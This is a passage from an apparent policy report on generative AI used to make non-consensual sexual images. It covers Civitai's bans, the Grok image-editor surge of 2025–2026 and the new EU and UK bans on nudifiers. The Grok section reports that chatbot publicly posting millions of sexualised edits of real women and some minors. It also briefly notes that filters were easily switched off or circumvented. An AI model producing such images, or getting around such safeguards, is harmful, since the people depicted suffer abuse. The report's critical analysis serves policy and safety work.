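The result is promising, but 2,500 training steps is not a large obstacle for a determined person, because hobbyists commonly train small add-ons for a few thousand steps on a home computer. The result also doesn't show what would happen with longer training, different settings or a method designed to defeat this defence.

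There is also no evidence yet from ordinary use. Kamachee and colleagues checked the technical reports of ten popular families of open video models and found no mention of unlearning, resistance to retraining, or tests of whether further training could make the model produce sexual content. A before-and-after comparison would require a developer to release a popular model with unlearning or resistance to retraining, and then someone to count how many sexual variants appeared and how soon.

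Version 2 of Stable Diffusion offers an indirect reason for optimism. Its users could have retrained it to restore the missing ability, and the 186 sexual variants suggest that a few did. For most, using version 1 was easier, so it is hard to know how many would have retrained version 2 if version 1 had not been available.

### Civitai removes variants of real people

Before Civitai removed variants of real people in May 2025, it had tried a narrower ban. In August 2024 it prohibited users from offering others small payments to make pictures or variants depicting real people. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 paid requests from October 2023 to January 2025 and found 323 for pictures or models of real people, 289 of them targeting women. Such requests continued after the ban, but the researchers don't report how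 many came before and after it, so the ban may still have reduced them.

Civitai's payment processors then put pressure on it. In April 2025 it stopped people from earning money with content that depicted real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. On 22 May it announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove all models and images depicting real people, including harmless ones. It had to finish removing them that week to continue talks with specialist payment companies. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) reported that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. By 27 May, the models had disappeared from the site's search results.

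Two counts from before the ban suggest how much Civitai had to remove. Hawkins and colleagues found more than 34,000 variants tagged "Celebrity". *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 models and add-ons and found that 33,804, about 15%, were flagged as depicting real people. The broad ban was simple to apply because moderators didn't have to judge what each variant was for, but it also removed variants that people used only for jokes or birthday cards.

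Civitai let uploaders keep access to their own files for a short time, and users had begun organising an archive before the announcement. By July, they had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned variants to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is roughly one in seven of the variants Hawkins and colleagues had counted. If users saved the most popular ones first, the 5,000 could account for much more than a seventh of the use. Other copies remained on people's own computers.

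Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without consent, but enforcement was slow. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that the variants were still available more than a week after 404 Media's report. One was designed to make sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. Hugging Face removed some, but not all, of the files after Transformer sent it the links.

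That variant had been on Hugging Face for almost five months. Kamachee and colleagues describe this as a delay in removing it despite repeated requests, but Transformer was counting from the upload. The upload came before Civitai's ban, so some people were copying variants to Hugging Face before they had to.

A year later, in June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that Hugging Face had removed some or all of the earlier uploaders' content. But most of those uploaders still had accounts, and the site hosted many similar variants, including more than a dozen from one user that targeted prominent people in and around politics.

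Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, small applications that run in a browser, so people can use them without downloading anything. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examines widely used Spaces and others that the investigators created. Of the requests they monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or sexualise a person. Only 3% of the Spaces they audited showed any sign of moderation. The investigation has no figures from before Civitai's ban, so it can't show that the ban sent people to Spaces, but it does show that they had an easy alternative.

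### What later counts measured

Wang and colleagues' study comes closest to measuring what happened after Civitai tightened its rules. They collected variants from eight hubs up to May 2026 and found a large burst of copying from Civitai to an archive site on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai announced its first changes. They call this a migration, but the burst doesn't mean that Civitai's users had moved. The archive collects copies from other hubs, so a few people or an automated program could have made most of the copies.

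They also counted new variants on Civitai that were advertised for harmful purposes, and found 451 in April and 446 in May. These figures are weak evidence about whether the ban on real people worked. The count includes copyrighted characters and many kinds of sexual content that Civitai still allowed, and the ban came so late in May that it could hardly have affected that month's total.

The study provides better evidence that removal was incomplete. Of the 8,318 harmful variants that Wang and colleagues found through the archive, 997 were no longer on Civitai but were still available elsewhere. The researchers don't say how many Civitai had removed in total, so it isn't possible to calculate what share remained available.

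Wang and colleagues' count of 935 variants of real people also isn't comparable with Hawkins and colleagues' 34,000 from before the ban, so the two figures don't show that 97% had disappeared. Wang and colleagues searched eight hubs for a limited list of words, while Hawkins and colleagues collected everything with a particular tag on one site. Many variants have only a person's name in the title, and a search for general terms would miss them.

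Ghosh and colleagues left the effect of the full ban to future research. A good study would follow a list of variants from before the ban and record which ones people could still find, how long that took and how often people downloaded them. If the search took a minute longer but downloads fell by half, the ban would have prevented a lot of use even though every file survived.

Restrictions on several hubs at once should also have more effect than a ban on one. In July 2025, Tensor.Art, another hub, announced temporary restrictions on pornographic and celebrity models, again because of payment companies. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that makers of such models were running out of easy places to host them. Payment companies can put pressure on several hubs at once, but they can also make hubs remove legal material, and the public has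 little say in the companies' decisions.

### When a large deepfake site closed

The best-designed comparison covers sites where people share sexual deepfakes. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a bill against publishing non-consensual intimate images, and a week later a large deepfake site closed. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether activity on three other forums then rose or fell.

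A simple before-and-after count could mistake a forum's ordinary growth for an effect of these events. The researchers therefore used a synthetic control, which estimates how the section for sexual fakes would have developed without them. They combined activity in the forum's other pornographic sections:

$$\hat{Y}_t = \sum_j w_j Y_{jt}$$

Here $Y_{jt}$ is the number of posts in section $j$ in week $t$. The weights $w_j$ add up to one, and the researchers chose them so that the combination closely matched the section for fakes before the events. The estimated effect is the difference between the real count and $\hat{Y}_t$ after the events.

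On the first forum, the section for fakes received an average of 737 more posts a week than the estimate. On the second, the section for AI-generated content received 103 more. On 4chan, a board for requests received 3,294 more. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86.1% were requests for sexual fakes. Many of these requests targeted girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

To check whether such differences could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the analysis on the other sections, treating each as the one the events were expected to affect. In all three cases, the section actually expected to change stood out most. The first forum's comparison had 27 sections, so the probability of that section coming top by chance was one in 27, or about 3.7%. On 4chan the probability was one in ten, which is much weaker evidence.

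The timing makes the cause uncertain. Activity on the first forum began to rise in mid-March, well before the vote and around the time of a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. 4chan was offline for part of April. Civitai also changed its rules in the same weeks, so some people who could no longer find a variant may have asked strangers to make the picture instead.

Users of the closed site probably account for only part of the increase. That site had about 49,000 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week, and the first forum alone gained more than five times that many per week. Unless the closed site was much busier in its last year, the forums must also have gained from something else, such as better generators or publicity about the bill.

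Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's results are good evidence that closing one site does not necessarily reduce abuse. They are weaker evidence about restricting access to generators, because people who lose a place to share pictures still have the same tools for making them. The new law's effect also depends on enforcement, and the researchers found no sign that the forums were taking material down.

### Withdrawn models and free trials

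Removing an open model from its original page limits access even less than banning variants does. Runway, a company that helped develop Stable Diffusion, removed its page for version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024. By then the model had been public for almost two years, and other users hosted copies on the same site. Programs that downloaded the model from the old address stopped working until someone directed them to a copy, which mainly inconvenienced ordinary developers.

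No study seems to have measured whether the August 2024 removal reduced misuse. Wang and colleagues found 4,812 harmful variants based on versions 1 and 2 of Stable Diffusion, but that total has built up since 2022. Counting new variants in the months before and after the removal would be more useful, although many people were already switching to newer models by then.

Stability AI restricted its models again in July 2025 by prohibiting their use for sexually explicit content. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) explains that Civitai responded by removing Stability AI's core models from its own hosted generator. The removal could inconvenience people who relied on Civitai's computers, but anyone with a copy of the weights could ignore the new rule.

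Midjourney's decision to end free trials in March 2023 had a better chance of working, because people could use its generator only through the company. Its founder, David Holz, blamed very high demand and abuse of the trials, though many people assumed the company was responding to fake pictures of Donald Trump being arrested and Pope Francis in a white puffer coat, which had just spread widely. Charging everyone makes it more expensive to evade a host's filters, because someone who loses an account has to pay for another.

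There are no public figures on how many harmful pictures people made with Midjourney before and after the change. Some people probably gave up when they had to pay, but they would have included students and hobbyists as well as people intending harm. Stable Diffusion was also still free. Midjourney could have measured part of the effect by comparing the share of requests its filters blocked in the weeks before and after the change, but it would have needed help from other hosts to learn where the people who left had gone.

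## Case report: Grok's image editor, 2025–2026

In January 2026 the social network X limited image generation by its chatbot, Grok, to paying users, much as Midjourney had ended its free trials three years earlier. In the preceding days, Grok had publicly posted millions of sexualised pictures, many of them altered photographs of real women. Because Grok is a hosted model and its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, also owned X, one company controlled the generator, the filters and the site where the pictures appeared.

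### From the "spicy" setting to one-click editing

xAI had already decided to allow sexual content. In August 2025, according to TechSpot, it gave Grok a "spicy" mode for that purpose. Adarsh (2025), in *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Feature lets you Generate Sexually Explicit Images*, describes it as a paid feature, so at that point paying was a way to get sexual content.

xAI opened image generation and editing to all users in December, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Anyone on X could then reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to change it, and the result would appear publicly under the original. They didn't need to download a model or train a variant on the person's face.

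On 28 December, Grok posted a picture of two girls in sexualised clothing, and it later estimated their ages at 12 to 16. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) points out that Grok's "apology" was only a response to a user's prompt, and that xAI had been silent for days. The apology is therefore not evidence of what the company knew or planned.

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after it, about 14 times as many. Editing was already available before the increase, so Musk's publicity probably contributed to it.

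### How researchers estimated the number of images

The largest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The Times and two others also made their own counts. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026), written for the research group AI Forensics, examines images from the first days of the surge. Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted images over 24 hours, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

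| Source | Period | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Realistic sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or 3 million |
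| Oh, in The Star | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Posts by Grok's account | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million, so each one represented about 231 images. An AI tool classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. To find images of children, the researchers used AI and then checked by hand whether the person was clearly under 18. They found 101, which scales up to about 23,000.

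Because the sample contained only 101 images of children, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The estimate of 3 million depends much less on chance than on the definition of a sexualised image, which included anyone in underwear or swimwear. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that figure is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and some sexualised images of children may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

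Conger and colleagues got their total of 4.4 million from a company that collects posts on X. They ran two AI models on images from 1 to 7 January, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and reviewed a selection by hand. They applied the resulting share of sexual images of women to all nine days. Their estimate is lower partly because it leaves out men and covers two fewer days.

Oh's rate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour is harder to reconcile with the others, since the 3 million images work out at about 11,400 an hour. TechSpot reports that Oh classed 85% of Grok's images as sexualised, which would put the total for all images at about 7,900 an hour, while the Times's figures average about 20,000. Oh may have chosen a quieter day or captured only some of the posts. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites a far lower estimate of roughly one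 non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, from Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content. Copyleaks counted only the stream of images it was watching and called its estimate conservative.

None of the large totals is limited to non-consensual images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate didn't look at prompts or original photographs, so its total of 3 million includes invented people, pictures that users requested of themselves, and photographs that were already sexual. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* found that 3% of requests were explicit and non-consensual. If that share applied to the 4.4 million images, there would still be about 130,000 such images in nine days.

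Bouchaud's separate collection of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok provides indirect evidence about consent. Of these posts, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of the replies came from someone other than the original poster. At least a quarter of the 50,000 posts were requests for images. Some of the original posters had shared pictures of other people, and some may have welcomed a joke. But in several cases a teenager posted a picture of herself with a harmless request, and men then told Grok to undress or degrade her, which it did.

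### A generator inside a social network

Nudifiers already existed, but their users still had to find an audience for the images. X had a ready audience that often included the victim. One woman whose picture Grok had sexualised replied that she had not given permission and told it to delete the image. During the 24 hours Oh studied, the other leading websites for such content averaged 79 new undressing images an hour, about one eighty-fifth of Grok's rate. The comparison covers only images that researchers could see, and people use many nudifiers in private.

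The victims also differed from those of most downloadable models of real people, which tend to depict women who are at least somewhat famous. Bouchaud used an AI model to look for public figures and found them in only 6% of Grok's pictures. An image editor needs just one photograph of a person, so it works as well on a classmate as on a film star.

Grok's public images were much easier to count than those made with open models, so the episode doesn't show that hosted models are more dangerous. It does show that keeping a model's weights private achieves little if the host doesn't filter well. OpenAI's experience with DALL·E 2 suggests that xAI could have prevented much of the abuse without limiting the number of users.

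Women made up 81% of the people in minimal clothing in Bouchaud's sample, but this is poor evidence of bias in the model because users were asking for women. Grok also produced Nazi symbols and Islamic State propaganda on request. This is further evidence of weak filters, but not of catastrophic risk, because such pictures don't teach anyone to make a weapon.

### Charging for images

X put image generation by Grok's account behind a paywall on 8 January (according to Conger and colleagues) or 9 January (according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate). The number of images fell sharply. This is good evidence that many people give up, or at least go elsewhere, when a free, public tool starts charging.

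A payment system checks only whether someone can pay. A person who wants to humiliate a former girlfriend may be more willing to pay than someone who wants a picture of a cat. A subscription also deters people less than a charge for each image, because after the first payment another picture costs nothing extra unless the host sets a cap. Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that the paywall "simply made that generation profitable".

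The fall in the total number of images can't show how well the paywall worked against abuse, because no published estimate gives the share of paying users' images that were sexualised. If the paywall had cut sexualised images by a hypothetical 90% from the earlier rate of about 273,000 a day, about 27,000 a day would have remained. Users could also still make sexual content in private, because the paywall on X didn't cover Grok's separate app and website.

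Payment makes offenders easier to trace, but that helps only if the host investigates, and a company that earns money from sexual content has mixed incentives. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) relays an estimate by anonymous former staff that adult uses made up well over half of Grok's traffic. Much of that use may be legal and harmless, but strict filters could still drive away many customers.

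### Blocking edits of real people

On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes such as bikinis. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, the rule applied to everyone, whether or not they paid and wherever they lived. Banning all such edits suits the problem much better than a paywall, because it doesn't require a filter to detect consent. It also stops people from trying on swimwear in their own photographs, which is a small loss.

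The block partly worked. About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A rule about types of clothing is easy to state, but it misses some degrading pictures because almost any clothes can appear in one.

The bigger gap in the restrictions was again outside X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the standalone app was still producing images that undressed real people. Indicator adds that, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. X had restricted the tool where journalists could easily see its images, so a fall in public images could not show how much abuse had stopped.

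Apple and Google could have removed the app from their stores, as they had done with similar apps from other developers. Twenty-eight women's groups, along with other campaigners, had asked them to act, but neither company had done so by the time of Engadget's report. Removing a popular general-purpose chatbot is harder than removing an obscure nudifier because it affects many more legitimate users and a much more powerful company.

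Stopping new edits also did not remove pictures that were already online. According to Engadget, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Even after X had removed a post, anyone with the picture's direct address could still view it.

In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that a WIRED investigation had found explicit fakes of prominent women still on the Grok platform. Five months after the January promises, journalists were still finding material that xAI had missed, and the company removed the links they had uncovered. An image online in June could have been made much earlier, so the finding is stronger evidence of poor moderation than of a failure to block new images.

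Outsiders have had trouble checking such promises more systematically. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, and that the problem on X extends well beyond Grok. One post promoting another tool, for example, asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes. Better filters on Grok would not stop such promotions.

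### Blocking by country and national bans

xAI also said it would stop users from generating pictures of real people in revealing clothes wherever such pictures are illegal. A host usually guesses a user's country from their internet address, which people can disguise. But the main weakness of blocking by country is that the person making a picture and the person in it may live in different places. If a country has strict laws, a block there restrains its residents but does nothing to stop a user abroad from editing their photographs. The same company had shown with its rule for Grok's account on X that it could apply a block worldwide.

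At least two governments, Malaysia's and Indonesia's, went further and announced temporary bans on Grok. A ban doesn't depend on the quality of the company's filters, and the threat of losing a whole market may persuade a company to improve them. But a ban also cuts off people who use the chatbot for homework or translation, and it too leaves users in other countries free to make images of the banning country's citizens. Rankin presents the paywall as a response to the bans and investigations together, so the effect of the bans can't be separated from that of the general outcry.

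### Investigations in Britain and the European Union

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. The investigation covers intimate image abuse, child sexual abuse material, and pornography that children could see, as described in Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue.

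Ofcom is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risk of sexual deepfakes spreading on its network. It is not investigating xAI, and says the law limits its power over images people create with standalone chatbots, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). The law was therefore weakest where xAI's own restrictions were weakest, on the separate app and website. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* reports that Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has opened a separate investigation.

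On 14 October, nine months after opening its case, Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The case was still open. Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before making a final one. This procedure protects a company from a hasty fine, but it is far too slow to stop a surge that produced millions of images in less than two weeks.

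The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Writing in December 2026, the week a new EU ban on nudifiers took effect, Vergnolle argues that the Act should have helped prevent the episode, and asks whether Europe needs more rules for AI or better enforcement of those it has. Her argument has some force, because X already had duties under the Act when the surge began. But a ban on a particular function leaves a company less room to argue over which measures are sufficient than rules about a platform's risks do.

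### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies, including X, SpaceX and Grok's developer, now a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Virginia had warned of possible legal action in October, according to Free Press Journal's *Virginia & Oregon Sue Elon Musk's Companies* (2026). The two states make similar claims under their consumer-protection laws.

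Virginia alleges that the developer left out industry-standard safeguards to attract users. It cites Grok's published instructions, which told the chatbot to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean someone was underage. It also alleges that X misled the public in January by announcing limits on edits of real people while the app and website still allowed such edits, and that the companies were slow to respond when users shared ways around the filters.

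In *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, the Virginia Attorney General's Office describes the suit as brought on behalf of the millions of Virginians with X accounts. Many victims of fake images have no X account, so a consumer-protection case fits them less well. Virginia is asking for $2,500 for each wilful violation, so the size of any penalty will depend on how the court counts violations. It also wants the companies to give up any profits from the violations.

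SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It says it takes action against offenders' accounts, informs the police, and adjusts its safeguards as abusers change tactics. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) notes that the company has also brought at least three federal lawsuits against users. In one, filed in July, it called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control". According to Novak's *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), the company said in that case that it had helped get at least 244 users arrested over child sexual abuse material.

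If the figure is right, those arrests are an advantage of hosted access. But an arrest comes after someone has made the picture, and most of the sexualised images in the estimates showed adults, whose cases may never reach the police. The description of Grok as neutral is less convincing, because the company wrote the chatbot's instructions, chose its filters and decided where its pictures would appear, and Grok's output on X changed within days of the company changing the rules. That doesn't settle whether the company's earlier choices broke the law, and no court has yet ruled on either state's allegations.

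## Legal bans on tools and checks of compliance

Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok under consumer-protection laws, which legislators wrote to address other problems. Most laws specifically about sexual fakes punish the people who make or share them but do not restrict the tools used to make them. DLA Piper's *Algorithm To Advantage* explains that in Britain it has been a crime since 6 February 2026 to create a fake intimate image of someone without consent, or to ask for one. Bans on some of these tools took effect in Britain and the European Union later in 2026.

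### What the EU bans

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act didn't include a ban on nudifiers. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the EU's Council and Parliament added one during negotiations, and the Council adopted its version in March 2026. By then Grok had posted millions of sexualised pictures. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, thinks this probably drew more public attention than any of the small nudifier sites had. Lawmakers' stated reasons all concerned misuse. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* quotes Michael McNamara, who led the work in Parliament, on the humiliation, bullying and threats that victims face.

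The ban is part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and has applied since 2 December. It covers AI systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The consent must be for making that material, so posting nude photos online does not count as consent to new ones. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

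| What the system makes | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| Realistic nude of a real adult who hasn't consented | Yes |
| Realistic nude of a real adult who has explicitly consented to it | No |
| Real adult in a bikini, with intimate parts covered | No |
| Nude of an invented adult | No |
| Cartoonish nude of a real adult | No |
| Existing nude photo with a new background | No |
| Existing nude photo altered to expose more | Yes |
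| Realistic sexual image of a child, even if wholly AI-made | Yes, with narrow exceptions such as police work |

The ban would probably not have covered a large share of the 3 million sexualised images in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate for Grok, because the estimate included anyone in underwear or swimwear (see the third row). X's rule of January 2026, which stopped Grok's account from putting real people in bikinis, is stricter than the law on this point.

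The regulation also forbids deployers, as the AI Act defines them, from using a system to make the banned material. The definition excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A pupil who uses AI to make a fake nude from a classmate's photo for fun is therefore a matter for criminal law and the school, while the AI Act applies to whoever offered the tool.

### A nudifier, a hosted generator and an open model

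A company that offers an AI system breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to produce the banned material. It also breaks the ban if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A dedicated nudifier is the easy case, because its purpose is to make the banned material. It could operate lawfully only if it could reliably obtain and prove the consent of the person in the picture. A checkbox where the uploader claims to have that consent is very weak evidence, since an abuser will tick it. A lawful service would probably have to contact the person depicted, and few of the people whose pictures are now put through nudifiers would agree.

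A general hosted generator such as ChatGPT Images falls under the second test. To find the system illegal, a regulator would have to show that users can get forbidden pictures repeatedly, not just once, and that the safeguards are inadequate. The company must also correct misuse that it observes or others report, including ways around its filters. Köver notes that for general systems, the ban applies to the part that produces the forbidden content, so a chatbot that failed the test could lose its image editor and keep answering questions.

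Grok's image editor would have had trouble passing a compliance check in early January, because the misuse was easy to repeat and had been public for days before X acted. The regulator would still have needed enough pictures showing exposed intimate parts, not just swimwear.

The ban is hardest to apply to open-weight models. It covers AI systems, and under the AI Act a model becomes a system only once someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A developer that publishes only weights could therefore argue that it hasn't offered a system. That argument is weaker if the release includes a ready-to-run program. The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its rules, but the exemption doesn't cover banned practices.

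It is also unclear what counts as significant technical modification. Users of the first Stable Diffusion could easily switch off its filter, which hardly seems significant. Training a model further on thousands of sexual pictures probably counts, but downloading a variant that someone else has trained probably doesn't. Köver explains that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as a new system. However, that person may be an anonymous hobbyist with no money to pay a fine.

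The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned that making open developers liable for every conceivable misuse could paralyse independent research and leave the market to a few large companies. The regulation takes some account of this concern. Under it, corrective measures should be reasonable for the particular system, including how its developer distributes it. An open developer can still clean its training data before release, and the regulation's preamble lists this as a possible safeguard.

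The position of model hubs is less clear. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, reports that AI Forensics investigated Hugging Face and found that seven of the nine top image tools would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. A Space that runs in a browser has an interface, so it looks much more like an AI system than a file of weights does. Regulators will have to decide whether the person who set it up, the hub or both are responsible for offering it.

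### What counts as a reasonable safeguard

The regulation sets no numerical threshold for "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Its preamble says safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden pictures or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. This helps a little, because a company can't defend a filter that is far worse than its competitors'. But the preamble doesn't say how much reduction is sufficient, so a company with a failure rate like the 1.64% in OpenAI's September test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 can't tell from the regulation whether it complies.

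Lawmakers have a good reason not to set a maximum failure rate, because a company could meet a limit of 1%, for example, by testing with easier prompts. A fixed limit would work only if regulators also wrote the test, kept the prompts secret and updated them as people found new ways around the filters.

The European Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Companies therefore had to comply before the guidance was final. Even final guidelines can't settle how the ban applies, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. The Commission describes its earlier guidelines on banned practices as non-binding.

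### Who enforces the ban, and the size of the fines

*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the data protection think tank FPF, calls enforcement of the AI Act's bans "highly fragmented and decentralized". The Commission's AI Office supervises systems built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X, and systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most others, so they will be responsible for most of the small nudifiers, which are often based abroad and run on someone else's model. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency does this job. Köver reports that it has received more than 40 new posts for its work under the AI Act.

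The maximum fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €2 million that runs a nudifier would therefore face at most €140,000, which it might treat as a cost of doing business. The power to take the service off the market matters more than the fine against such a company, but a regulator can use that power only if it can find the operator or persuade other companies to cut the service off.

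### Indicator's check on the first day

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the publication Indicator checked the ten most-visited nudifiers and found nine still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. In October the sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU, about a sixth of their worldwide total. Their main response to the law seemed to be checkboxes and pop-up warnings that asked users to confirm they had consent.

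Indicator then gave ten sites a realistic photo of a person who didn't exist. No site rejected the photo for its content. Eight began undressing the person without asking for payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

These results are strong grounds for suspecting that the sites broke the law, but they can't prove it. The ban protects identifiable people, and the test photo didn't show a real person. A site could in theory have accepted the photo because it recognised it as AI-made, while refusing photos of real people, though that is hard to believe of sites that advertise undressing people in uploaded photos. Testing with a stranger's photo would have ruled out this possibility, but it would also have created the kind of image that the law is meant to prevent.

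The check does not show that the ban has failed, either. Authorities had had only a few hours to enforce it, and the October visits came before it applied. The October figure will be more useful later, as a baseline. If visits from the EU fall by half in 2027 while visits from elsewhere stay level, the ban will probably be part of the reason, even if people who look for the sites can still reach all of them.

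Mantzarlis suggests two ways to test compliance properly. Regulators could get full access to how a nudifier processes uploaded photos, or the law could protect testers who use real photos that people have donated for testing. In the second method, the volunteer would agree to the test, but the tester wouldn't give the site proof of consent. If the site made the nude picture anyway, the regulator would know that it doesn't check consent. The volunteers would need firm guarantees about what happened to the pictures, since the site's operator would also have a copy.

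### Britain's two offences

Britain has criminalised some tools. On 23 February 2026, the government proposed an offence of making or supplying nudifiers (Home Office and Ministry of Justice, 2026), and the law, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, received Royal Assent on 29 April (Kingsley Napley, 2026). The Act also creates an offence for tools that make sexual images of children.

| | Nudifiers | Generators of child sexual abuse images |
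|---|---|---|
| Making or supplying one | Crime | Crime |
| Possessing one | Not covered | Crime |
| Maximum sentence | 3 years | 5 years |
| Status | In force since 29 June 2026 | Not in force in late August 2026 |

For nudifiers, the court asks whether a reasonable person would think the tool was made or supplied to create fake intimate images. The accused has a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use without consent. The British offence is narrower than the EU's ban because it probably doesn't cover a general image generator with carelessly designed filters. It is also harsher, since company directors who agreed to the crime can go to prison. It covers British nationals and companies that act abroad, but British police will have trouble reaching a foreign operator. In October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026)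 gave police guidance on the offence.

The offence for child sexual abuse tools is aimed at offenders who train ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence won't criminalise AI developers. The factsheet also describes an anonymous webpage linking to models made to depict 128 named victims of past abuse. British law already banned the pictures those models produce, and the new offence will extend the ban to the models themselves. The online copy of the Act from late August still marked the offence as not yet in force.

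A ban on possession makes it harder to improve model safety, because testers would ordinarily have to try to produce abuse images to find out whether a model can. Without legal permission, a developer has to guess from milder tests, such as whether the model draws both children and adult nudity. The British act lets a government minister authorise suitable organisations to possess these tools for testing. The EU also allows such testing, but only where national law gives a defence. Authorised testing could make it much easier to judge whether a safeguard is reasonable, since a regulator would no longer have to rely on a company's own system card.

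### The companies that nudifiers depend on

A nudifier needs a web host and ways to take payments and attract users. Indicator found that the sites it checked relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta ran advertisements for the platform behind one of them. These companies are easier to find than the nudifiers' operators and have much more to lose.

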